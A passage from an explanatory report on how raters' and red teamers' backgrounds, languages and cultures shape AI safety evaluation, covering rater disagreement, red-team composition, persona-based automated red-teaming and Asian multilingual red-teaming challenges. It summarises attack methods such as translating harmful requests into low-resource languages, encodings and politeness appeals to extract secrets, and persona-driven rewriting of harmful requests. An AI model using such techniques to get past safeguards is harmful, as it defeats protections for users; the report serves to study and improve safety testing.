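Rastogi and colleagues point out that pictures are more open to interpretation than text, which may explain part of this reversal. The choice of pictures probably explains more. In the original competition, about 44% of the pictures had received "unsafe" votes from all five experts. The study favoured pictures that had split the experts or that most of them had passed, so that share fell to 5.5%. Because this removed most of the cases in which the experts had caught the harm, the 25% figure doesn't measure how much a developer's trained raters miss in ordinary work.

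Experts agree with one another more. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that, on average, about four of the five experts gave a picture the same rating. But training can create agreement by teaching them all the same policy, including its gaps. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the experts, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

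Experts in the same field can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to different clinical frameworks, not demographics. The verdict on how the hospital's chatbot responds to a patient in despair may therefore depend on which psychiatrist judges it.

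### How much does background explain?

Demographics explain little of why some raters are stricter than others. Saakyan and colleagues analysed eight datasets, including DIVE and DICES-990, with multilevel models. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5% on average, with reductions of 8.9% for DIVE and 7.4% for DICES-990. Adding the part of the world that raters came from, grouped by the values people express in international surveys, removed roughly another 5%. About nine-tenths of the variation in strictness therefore remained among raters in the same categories.

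Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. Two raters may differ only because one of them was tired. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 19 people rated some of the DICES-990 conversations again after four months, and 11 changed at least ten of their answers. Ten changes are few among thousands of answers, but one person changed 3,199.

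Raters also differ in ways that don't follow demographic lines. *D3CODE* (2024) grouped raters of offensive language both by region and by their answers to questions about morality. The most cohesive group gave little weight to any of the moral values in the survey. However, the moral groups varied a lot in cohesion, and the regional groups were generally more distinct. Saakyan and colleagues cite evidence that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety judgements better than demographics do. They still recommend recruiting by demographics and culture, because information about values is expensive to collect.

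This evidence rules out treating one rater as representative of a whole category. It weakens the case for a varied panel less, because groups that differ little on average can still differ widely on particular outputs. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival or self-expression. For about 10% of the items they examined, exactly one group probably considered the item unsafe. In one case, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to an attack on the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

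The 10% figure is rough because an item could qualify with as few as three raters from a group, and the cut-off was a probability of just over one half. With a cut-off of 0.7, the share drops to about 3%. Even 3% of borderline outputs would be worth finding for a chatbot with millions of users, but a developer can't assume that every such disagreement is cultural.

### Turning disagreement into a decision

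However many views the raters hold, an engineer has to decide whether to fix an output or leave it alone. Majority vote is the usual way, and its verdict depends on who is in the room. If a share g of a panel is Black and the rest is White, the expected share of "unsafe" votes for the lynching conversation is

0.70g + 0.36(1 − g).

The share of "unsafe" votes passes one half only when Black raters make up more than 41% of the panel. On a panel that is one-eighth Black, about 40% would vote "unsafe", and the conversation would count as safe. On a small panel, the result also depends on chance. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had 40 raters for each of their 990 conversations, and the raters split nearly evenly on about a quarter of them. If 40% of all raters would call a conversation unsafe, a panel of five will produce an "unsafe" majority 32% of the time.

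A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that averaging presents a value judgement as a fact, and that models trained on such labels become overconfident about the cases where people disagree. Its evidence comes from one dataset of social-media posts with three raters per post, too few to tell a real difference of opinion from a misreading.

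In-group priority gives the decision to the people the output is about. Two randomly chosen White raters would both have let the lynching conversation pass 41% of the time, compared with 9% for two Black raters. Weidinger and colleagues argue that lived experience is a form of expertise, and that affected communities have a stronger claim to judge offences against themselves. In-group priority works best for slurs and stereotypes about a clearly defined group. It helps little when the output gives a wrong dose, and members of some groups agree so little that two of them may not represent the rest. Giving every group a veto would also block many harmless outputs. If each of 30 panels wrongly objects to 5% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent, 79% of harmless outputs will be vetoed by at least one panel.

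Arbitration produces a single verdict and a written reason for it. In STAR, the arbitrators usually weighed both explanations and reached a view of their own. Their reasons also showed that the instructions were unclear about whether a story containing stereotypes breaks the rule, and whether a chatbot is to blame if a user tricks it. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the arbitrators' verdicts were better than a vote. Arbitration begins only when two raters disagree sharply, so it can't help when both overlook the same thing.

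A developer can instead report the results for each group, in this case 36% and 70%. This preserves the most information but requires many raters. Measuring a gap on a single output to within 10 points may take 200 people per group. Comparing the average strictness of two groups over a large set of outputs takes far fewer people. If individuals differ by 20 points, as in the earlier example, about 32 per group are enough. Reporting by group doesn't settle what to do, but it lets decision-makers see whose judgments they would be overruling.

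These methods can work together because disagreements have different causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three remedies: clarifying the instructions, refining the policy and designing the system for plural values. If the hospital's raters disagree about whether "take it with food" is a sufficient warning, a pharmacist can rewrite the instructions. But better instructions may not settle a disagreement about a remark on a patient's weight, because the raters may already understand one another.

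The hospital should choose a rule for settling disagreements between raters before it sees the ratings. It could let pharmacists decide about doses without a vote. For remarks about race, religion or disability, it could ask several patients from the group concerned to judge, with an arbitrator for cases where they disagree. It should also keep every individual rating so that, if a patient later complains, staff can check whether a rater raised the same objection and was outvoted.

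## Do people with different backgrounds find different failures?

Suppose the hospital chatbot has two equally common kinds of failure: it gives wrong doses, and it misunderstands how patients describe their symptoms. A pharmacist who tests it misses 10% of the wrong doses and 90% of the misunderstandings, or half of all failures. The hospital can afford one more red teamer, either another pharmacist just like the first or a patient advocate who misses 90% of the wrong doses and 10% of the misunderstandings. Each would miss half of all failures working alone, so the hospital has no reason to prefer either one based on individual performance.

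### How two people's blind spots combine

Let a(x) be the probability that one red teamer misses failure x, and b(x) the probability that the other does. If they work separately, both miss it with probability a(x) × b(x). With E standing for the average over all failures, the share that both miss is

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b).

The covariance, Cov(a,b), is positive if the two people tend to miss the same failures and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. Two pharmacists both miss 1% of the wrong doses and 81% of the misunderstandings, which averages 41%. The pharmacist and the advocate both miss 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of each kind. The product E[a]E[b] is 25% for either pair, so the difference comes entirely from the covariance, which is +16 percentage points for the pharmacists and −16 for the mixed pair.

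Hiring more pharmacists reduces the share of missed failures slowly. A team of n pharmacists misses (0.1ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ)/2 of the failures, which is still 17% for a team of ten. A team made up only of pharmacists would need 17 of them to miss fewer failures than one pharmacist and one advocate.

The formula comes from research on conventional software. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used it to compare repeating one method of finding faults with combining two. If both applications use the same method, then a = b and the covariance is the variance of a, which can't be negative. Repeating a method therefore never does better than independence would predict, and does worse whenever the method finds some faults more easily than others.

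Testers' ability matters as well as their backgrounds. If two people independently miss a failure with probabilities a and b, they both miss it with probability ab. Since (a − b)² can't be negative, ab is at most (a² + b²)/2, so a mixed pair never does worse than the average of the two matched pairs. But it can do worse than the better matched pair. If one person has a 10% chance of missing each failure and another has a 50% chance, two people like the first would both miss 1% of failures on average, while the mixed pair would miss 5%.

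However, a much weaker red teamer can be the better hire. Suppose the advocate finds no wrong doses and only a quarter of the misunderstandings. She misses 87.5% of failures on her own, so a hospital that ranked candidates by their individual results would turn her down. But she and the pharmacist together miss (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.75)/2, or about 39%, slightly less than the 41% that two pharmacists miss.

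### A test on railway software

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment with simulated railway-signalling programs. Psychologists trained some computer science students to check code by reading it, and others to test it by running it. The students then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers.

On average, a checker missed 43% of the faults and a tester 48%, but they tended to miss different ones. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 78% of the checkers and 19% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would together miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. So a checker should prefer a tester as a partner, even though testers did worse alone. The figures for pairs are predictions from individual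 results, since nobody in the experiment worked in pairs. Partners who talk to each other might do better than predicted if they share ideas, or worse if they both follow the same one.

A red team may know which kinds of failure each person tends to miss, and that can be enough to choose a partner, even though the team can't look up the miss rate for a failure nobody has found yet. In the railway experiment, 70% of checkers and 29% of testers missed a typical fault in the labels for train routes, compared with 33% and 55% for other faults. Using only these four numbers, the model predicts that a mixed pair will miss 18.8% of faults, almost the same as before. For two checkers it predicts 20.7%, which is too low because some faults within each kind are harder to find than others.

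These calculations count every fault equally. Littlewood and colleagues also weighted faults by how often they make a program fail. The same formula holds with these weights, but the best team may change. An advocate who finds twenty rare misunderstandings may prevent less harm than a pharmacist who finds one wrong dose for a common medicine.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page made a better-known and bolder argument for varied teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team of randomly selected problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals.

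The problem solvers in their simulation were simple programs searching for the highest of 2,000 values arranged around a circle. Each program had three different step lengths between 1 and 20. For each length, it checked the value that many places ahead and moved there if it was higher. It stopped when none of the three steps led to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten with the best individual scores.

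Hong and Page's explanation is that the best solvers tend to be alike. Thompson (2014) rejects their conclusion in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, but her rerun of the simulation illustrates this similarity. Five of her ten best solvers used just two sets of step lengths in different orders, and three of those five used 6, 10 and 17. Solvers with the same step lengths get stuck in the same places, whatever order they use them in.

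Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes every solver sometimes gets stuck, another solver can always make progress from there, one solver is the best, and several copies of a solver do no better than one. A large enough random group then contains every kind of solver and always finds the highest value. If the pool the solvers are drawn from is much larger still, its best members are all copies of the single best solver, so as a group they sometimes get stuck.

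Thompson objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. In her example with six kinds of solver, the theorem compares fifty solvers drawn at random with the best fifty from 10,000 draws, who are all identical copies of the best solver. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty real people would divide up the work. She also gives a counterexample to the theorem as published, though adding an assumption fixes it.

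Thompson objects that the random team in the simulation may have won because it was random. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions in which two solvers' lists of steps differ. Thompson found that teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But the measure treats the lists 6, 10, 17 and 17, 6, 10 as completely different, although solvers with these steps get stuck in the same places. Her result is therefore a good argument against this measure, but a weaker one against combining solvers that get stuck in different places.

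*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicated Hong and Page's work, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that their models give no reliable evidence of when. It probably depends on the task. According to research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability when it solves hard technical problems. Finding a complicated way to break into a system is probably closer to a hard technical problem.

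The simulation is a warning to anyone choosing a red team that the ten top scorers may all be good at the same thing. The covariance formula is more useful because it gives a condition under which adding someone different from the rest of the team helps more than adding someone better. Neither includes race, gender or nationality. The railway checkers and testers were all computer science students who differed in their training. Demographic variety improves a red team's coverage only to the extent that it changes which failures people miss, and the size of that effect has to be measured.

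### Are people better at attacking a chatbot about their own group?

The STAR study came close to measuring whether people with different backgrounds find different failures, since half of its attacks on demographic groups came from members of the targeted group. Members' attacks got the chatbot to break some rule 41% of the time, compared with 35% for outsiders' attacks (p = 0.10). Outsiders' attacks were slightly more likely to make it break the specific rule named in the instructions, at 29% compared with 26% (p = 0.30).

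The study found no clear difference, but it doesn't rule one out. Based on margins of error estimated from the p-values, members could be anywhere from roughly 1 percentage point worse to 13 points better at breaking any rule, and from 9 points worse to 3 points better at breaking the named one.

Members and outsiders can have identical success rates and still find different failures. The pharmacist and the advocate, for example, each find half of the chatbot's failures, but mostly different ones. Success rates estimate E[a] and E[b] in the formula, but not the covariance. If members and outsiders each succeed in 26 out of 100 attacks, both groups may have found the same 26 faults, or they may have found 52 different ones between them.

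Success rates don't show whether two groups find the same failures, even when the rates are far apart. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red broke the target in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers did so in 13%. Together they could have broken anywhere from 84%, if the humans succeeded only where GPT-Red did, to 97%, if they succeeded only where it failed.

STAR's design may also have made the red teamers behave more alike, because its detailed instructions left them little to choose beyond a topic and their wording. Another reason for matching red teamers to groups was that Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group, and so to write attacks more like those of real hostile users. Success rates don't measure how realistic attacks are in this sense.

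### What different crowds looked for

Early red teams were not very diverse. Weidinger and colleagues note that in previous work, including Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers, most red teamers identified as White, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. Few organisations report such figures. STAR recruited for diversity, but all its participants lived in the United States, and it fell short of its targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

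Weidinger and colleagues also compared what different crowds had tried. They took nearly 15,000 conversations from Anthropic's study, the 2023 DEF CON event, STAR, and chats in which users of a proprietary chatbot had flagged a problem. Software grouped the conversations by similarity into 20 clusters, and reviewers named the themes. The table gives the share of each collection that fell under five of these themes.

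| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

STAR's conversations followed its instructions, which often named a race or gender to target. The Anthropic and DEF CON exercises gave people more freedom, but their conversations also clustered around certain themes, which were different ones. The exercises also differed in their chatbots, dates and rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of people's backgrounds. For example, it can't show whether people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, asked about passwords because they were hackers.

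All three crowds neglected the same areas. Advice, image analysis and software made up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of the red teamers'. Some of this gap has causes other than neglect. For instance, STAR's participants couldn't upload documents, and a user may flag an answer that is merely unhelpful. Still, a fourth crowd with similar instructions would probably have neglected these areas too, whoever was in it.

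Instructions can therefore provide some of the variety that organisers hope to get from recruitment. Because STAR spread its attacks across combinations of race and gender, Weidinger and colleagues found that the chatbot was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-White women. Looking at race and gender separately had shown no significant differences. But people who follow a detailed script have less room to use what they know. Weidinger and colleagues warn that this may be especially a problem for specialists, and suggest giving them the instructions only as a starting point.

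### Can a program invent the missing people?

Describing people to a language model is cheaper than recruiting them. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added invented people, or personas, to RainbowPlus, an automated red-teaming method. In RainbowPlus, a language model rewrites harmful requests to fit a risk category and a style of attack. In *Persona Teaming*, the model also gets a description of a person and rewrites the request as that person might.

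The researchers wrote four personas. Two were "red-teaming experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, with skills and motives suited to causing trouble. The other two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, described mainly by their background and daily life. The software could also generate personas of either type to suit each request. A judge model scored how well the new persona and the current one fitted the request, and the software kept the higher-scoring one.

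In this first study, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, replied to them and judged the replies. Attacks succeeded 11% of the time without a persona, 28% with the historical revisionist persona and 13% with either ordinary-user persona. With 2,000 attempts per condition, the margin of error on the ordinary users' 2-point gain is about 2 percentage points even if the attempts are independent, so that gain could easily have been chance.

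Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, repeated the experiment on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, all now well behind the leading models. The table shows averages over the six models. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the attacks share fewer words.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
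| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made the attacks more successful, while ordinary-user personas made little difference. Two handwritten personas of each type are weak evidence on their own, but the far more numerous generated personas followed the same pattern. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and goals increase success, while details of everyday life increase variety. The evidence on variety is mixed, since attacks written as the stay-at-home mother were less varied than attacks written without a persona.

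Personas also worked best when added to RainbowPlus's fixed lists of risks and attack styles. Without the lists, the success rate fell to 19.0% for generated experts and 14.2% for generated users. On one Qwen model, the generated users' attacks came out almost the same as the original requests.

The variety score measures wording, and different words don't necessarily expose different failures. Two questions to the hospital chatbot that differ only in the name of a medicine may reveal two separate errors in its database, while two with no words in common may reveal the same error. Deng and colleagues also used measures that compare the meaning of the attacks, but these still describe the attacks rather than the failures they expose. Because every condition drew on the same harmful requests, they could roughly estimate the covariance by checking which requests succeeded with one persona and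 failed with another.

In the 2025 study, Deng and colleagues acknowledged that judge models like the one they used may do poorly on subjective questions such as bias against marginalised communities, and they had no human ratings to check the results against. If a persona did uncover a slur that only members of the targeted group would recognise, the judge might well have marked the reply as safe.

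### People working with personas

In the 2026 study, 11 professional AI testers also tried a version of the tool that let them write personas and edit the resulting attacks. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote in the first person than when they invented somebody else. One said that writing "I" felt too close. A red teamer's own background may therefore contribute less than an organiser expects if using it feels self-incriminating.

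All the participants said that the program's attacks surprised them, even though they had written the personas. The number of edits a person made to these attacks correlated strongly with the number that succeeded (r = 0.79), while the number of personas they wrote correlated negatively with success (r = −0.68). Both figures are very uncertain because there were only 11 participants, and they always used the persona tool last, after practising with other methods. Still, the results suggest that writing many personas without working on the attacks is unlikely to help a red teamer much.

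The personas were not convincing substitutes for the people they described. One participant said that most of the attacks sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas can be stereotypical and don't replace lived experience. They recommend having someone from the community review or help write a persona when the stakes are high. A persona also can't add knowledge the model lacks. If the model's training data doesn't include a regional word for a symptom, inventing a patient from that region won't produce it.

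Personas may be more useful for checking whether a system treats people equally. The hospital's engineers could ask the same question about a medicine in the words of a retired farmer, a tired parent and someone still learning English, and compare the answers. Real volunteers would probably ask slightly different questions, making the answers harder to compare. Deng and colleagues also advise reporting which personas failed to cause harm, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of which groups attack best.

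### The missing comparison

None of these AI studies counted how many distinct failures people from different backgrounds found in common. Without that number, nobody can say whether a demographically varied team finds more distinct failures than a uniform team of the same size and skill.

An experiment could directly measure whether people with different backgrounds find different failures. Organisers would give people from two backgrounds the same system, time, pay and instructions. Raters who didn't know who had written which attack would judge the results and merge reports of the same fault. The organisers could then compare how many serious faults mixed pairs and same-background pairs find. They would also need to record people's professions and experience. Otherwise, results from a team of Black nurses and White programmers might seem to show an effect of race when the difference came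 from their professions.

The overlap can also be used to estimate how many faults remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a red team can do the same with faults. If one person finds m faults, another finds n, and k of them are the same, the estimated total is m × n / k. This assumes that the covariance is zero. Suppose the hospital chatbot has 1,000 faults. Two pharmacists find 500 each, of which 410 are the same, so they have found 590 between them. The formula gives a total of about 610, so they conclude that only about 20 faults are left when 410 are. A team of similar people can therefore miss many faults and also underestimate how many it has missed.

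Planting faults in a test copy avoids this problem and also lets the organisers record who misses which faults and calculate the covariance. But somebody has to think of the faults first, so the people who plant them should have varied backgrounds too.

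## What does testing in other languages and cultures reveal?

A chatbot that passes every test in English can still fail a patient who writes in Tamil or Khmer. One possible cause is weaker safeguards outside English. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this raised the share of requests that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The requests meant the same thing in every language, and recognizing them as harmful required no knowledge of a particular culture.

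The other cause is missing local knowledge. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user in France who wants to thank somebody with a present. A model might suggest chrysanthemums, which people there associate with death. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse, and a rater who doesn't know the custom would see nothing wrong with the answer. Red teamers need local knowledge too. Choi and colleagues tested whether models would help with fraud involving *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay. Nobody would come up with that test by translating English prompts about fraud.

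The hospital can look for weaker safeguards by translating its existing tests and comparing the results. However, the translated tests won't cover any harm that is missing from the English ones.

### Singapore's 2024 challenge

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), the experts first chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their own countries. IMDA gave them a list of nine categories based on an American test. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance.

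| Country | Main concerns, in order |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race and ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race and ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race and ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
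| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

The same category of bias could mean different things in different places. For example, Vietnamese participants worried about bias against the young, since older people get more respect in Vietnam.

The experts then spent half a day testing four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. Experts from each country tested three of them under codenames, in English and in a regional language. IMDA told the participants to write like ordinary users and not to use hacking tricks. They submitted replies they considered biased, and trained raters accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 submissions, or 60%.

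Of the accepted submissions, 86.1% needed only one prompt, so bias can appear in ordinary use without a long attempt to provoke it. But the scoring encouraged short conversations. A success with one prompt earned three points and a success with three prompts earned one, and IMDA asked participants not to use more than three prompts. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often longer conversations produce biased responses.

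Some of the failures would have been hard for an outsider to see. In one case, a model wrote a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the illegal gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. These choices follow ethnic stereotypes that a Singaporean would recognize but a rater in Ohio might miss. In another case, the Thai team told a model that a certain idiom described stubborn old women, although Thais often use it for somebody clever and experienced. The model repeated the insulting meaning as if it were correct.

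"Positive" stereotypes were surprisingly effective at drawing out biased answers. Models answered when asked which Chinese city is the richest or which part of South Korea has the prettiest people. Safety training probably concentrates on insults and overlooks compliments, even though calling one region's people the prettiest ranks everyone else below them. However, some of these prompts forced the model to choose, and IMDA suspects that models may simply pick the first option. In the South Korean example, the model chose the person from Seoul, who was listed first. Asking again with the order reversed would show whether the model had a preference.

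The raters also faced difficult decisions. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity. IMDA thought penalising the model might be unwarranted, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

An online round in December added Tamil and drew 308 people from seven countries. Raters accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions, or 61%, almost the same share as for the invited experts. The experts averaged about 25 accepted submissions each in half a day, while the online participants averaged six over twelve days. But the online participants could come and go as they liked, so this comparison is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

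### Why 69.4% is not a failure rate

IMDA reports that 69.4% of the successes at the in-person event (927 of 1,335 accepted submissions) were in regional languages. This is a share of all successes, not the rate at which the models failed in those languages. Participants also submitted more in regional languages (1,380 of 2,209 submissions), so those languages would have accounted for 62.5% of the successes even if raters had accepted the same share of submissions in every language.

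The acceptance rates are a better comparison. Raters accepted 49.2% of the English submissions and 67.2% of the regional ones. But these aren't failure rates either, because participants submitted only replies that they already considered biased. The number of successes in a language is roughly

attempts × failure rate × share of failures that the red teamer notices × share of those that the rater accepts.

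A red teamer's language skills can affect several of these factors. Suppose a Thai linguist writes 60 prompts in Thai and 40 in English, and the model's replies are biased 30% of the time in both languages. She notices all 18 failures in Thai but only 9 of the 12 in English. If the raters accept every failure she reports, Thai accounts for 18 of her 27 successes, or 67%, although the model is equally biased in both languages. She may also write subtler prompts in Thai, which would raise the Thai failure rate itself.

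Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English submissions, while each country also had its own rater for the regional language. The gap in acceptance rates was largest for biases specific to one country, such as caste, where raters accepted 44.3% of the English submissions and 77.3% of the regional-language ones. The models may have been worse at avoiding these biases in regional languages, or the raters in Singapore may have missed some of them in English. Having the same local raters score both sets would help separate these explanations.

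### The 2026 challenge

In IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, over 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret strings of text from seven simulated apps, including a chatbot and a vending machine. They had three hours to attack the apps in English and in a regional language. An attack succeeded only if it obtained the secret, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful. The results are therefore better evidence about weaker safeguards than the bias results are.

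The full account, IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), gives the share of attempts that succeeded for four kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in its phrasing | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Using unusual spellings or encodings | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appealing to politeness, custom or authority | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

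The apps did much worse in regional languages against one kind of attack, somewhat worse against another and about the same against a third. Appeals to politeness, custom or authority worked better in English. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the apps were "far more secure" in English, which oversimplifies these figures. IMDA doesn't give the number of attempts behind each rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The same people attacked the same apps in both languages, so they could use what they had learned in one language in the other.

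According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary of the event, one participant needed 58 techniques and 1.09 hours to extract the secret from an app in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. This is the most striking result, but it comes from one person and one app. With more than 80 people and seven apps, IMDA had over 500 such pairs to choose an example from, and the most extreme one will always look impressive. The immediate success in Khmer may also have been partly luck, because the *Challenge Report* includes a case in which a question in Khmer got the secret from an app on one occasion and nothing on another, when only the secret was different.

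The Vietnamese team quickly found a weakness in the Vietnamese apps, but did not get comparable results when it sent Vietnamese prompts to apps in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants found that formal Malay, translated directly from English, was less effective than colloquial Malay. If the hospital tested its chatbot only with formal translations, it might conclude that the Malay version was safer than it is.

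### Running the same tests in several languages

Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, introduced SGToxicGuard, a set of tests in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's everyday variety of English. It covers three tasks. A model has to reply to a hateful remark, fill in the blank in a hateful sentence about an unnamed group, or turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet. Hu and colleagues tested six models, all of them small or now well behind the leading ones. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

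| | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies in conversation | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.37% |
| Blanks filled with a vulnerable group | 2.96% | 8.79% | 40.49% | 8.26% | 72.79% |
| Hateful tweets | 1.52% | 32.20% | 15.02% | 15.56% | 44.95% |

All six models did best in English when writing tweets. Even switching from English to Singlish made GPT-4o mini about 20 times as likely to write a hateful tweet. A developer who tested only conversation would have missed this, because the results there were almost the same across languages.

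Training a model on a region's languages did not reliably make it safer. SeaLLM, which its developers adapted to Southeast Asian languages, gave hateful replies in conversation 14.64% of the time in Tamil and 2.89% in English. SEA-LION rarely gave hateful replies until Hu and colleagues put two hateful examples in the prompt. Its rate then rose to 8.78% in English and 61.52% in Chinese.

The judge was GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models under test. Hu and colleagues found that it largely agreed with people on a sample of replies. But it often picks a vulnerable group in Tamil, so it is not an ideal judge of hatred in that language.

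The largest effort by governments found a smaller gap. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that human raters found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it.

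Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. At least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. One scored about 8% lower in English than in its best language, and the other 14% lower. The best of nine languages will often beat English by chance, so this doesn't prove that English privacy safeguards are weaker. Most results also come from a single run with few raters per language.

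The Canadian team found that a translated test may no longer measure harm. They translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to check whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there.

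### Building tests from local fact-checks

Disinformation depends heavily on local knowledge, because a false story that causes a riot in one country may mean nothing in another. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) tried to get this knowledge from fact-checkers by collecting 9,815 articles about false or misleading claims, in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. Software grouped the claims into 501 broader narratives. For each narrative, a language model mapped the people, places and events involved and their connections, and an attacking model used the map to write a request for a misleading tweet.

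Averaged over four models, requests based on a single claim succeeded 60% of the time. This rose to 69% when the attacking model was given a group of related claims, and to 74% when it used the map. Against GPT-4o, the full method succeeded at least 88% of the time in all four combinations of language and country. Against Llama-3.1-70B, it succeeded 93% of the time in Hindi, 83% in American English and 55% in Spanish, so the model was better defended in Spanish than in American English.

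GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and acted as the judge, and Cuevas and colleagues regenerated attacks until it rated them harmful. They acknowledge that this could inflate the success rate when GPT-4o was also the target, although attacks written by a Llama model gave similar results. The small gap between languages for GPT-4o may also mean only that its defences against disinformation were poor in every language.

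The content of the attacks depended more on country than on language. None of the five people who appeared most often in the American narratives were among the top five in the Indian ones, but the lists for two languages within the same country shared many names. Translating the American attacks into Hindi would therefore have produced disinformation about the wrong people for India.

The method reduces the work for local people but still depends on them. Fact-checkers had already found and investigated every claim, and members of the research team who knew the languages and countries reviewed each attack. They also checked the judge model's scores. The agreement between two human reviewers and the judge was 0.962 for the United States and 0.650 for India. The lower figure came from one strict Indian reviewer, while the other agreed with the judge perfectly. A team with only one Indian reviewer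 could have found the judge excellent or unreliable, depending on which reviewer it had.

### Can software replace local people?

Translating test prompts is a cheap way to find weaker safeguards, but machine translations often need repair. The Canadian team found that software confused Cantonese with Mandarin and that its translations needed heavy editing. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), 50 people from Southeast Asia were told to edit every machine translation because none sounded completely natural. They also wrote new prompts about their own countries.

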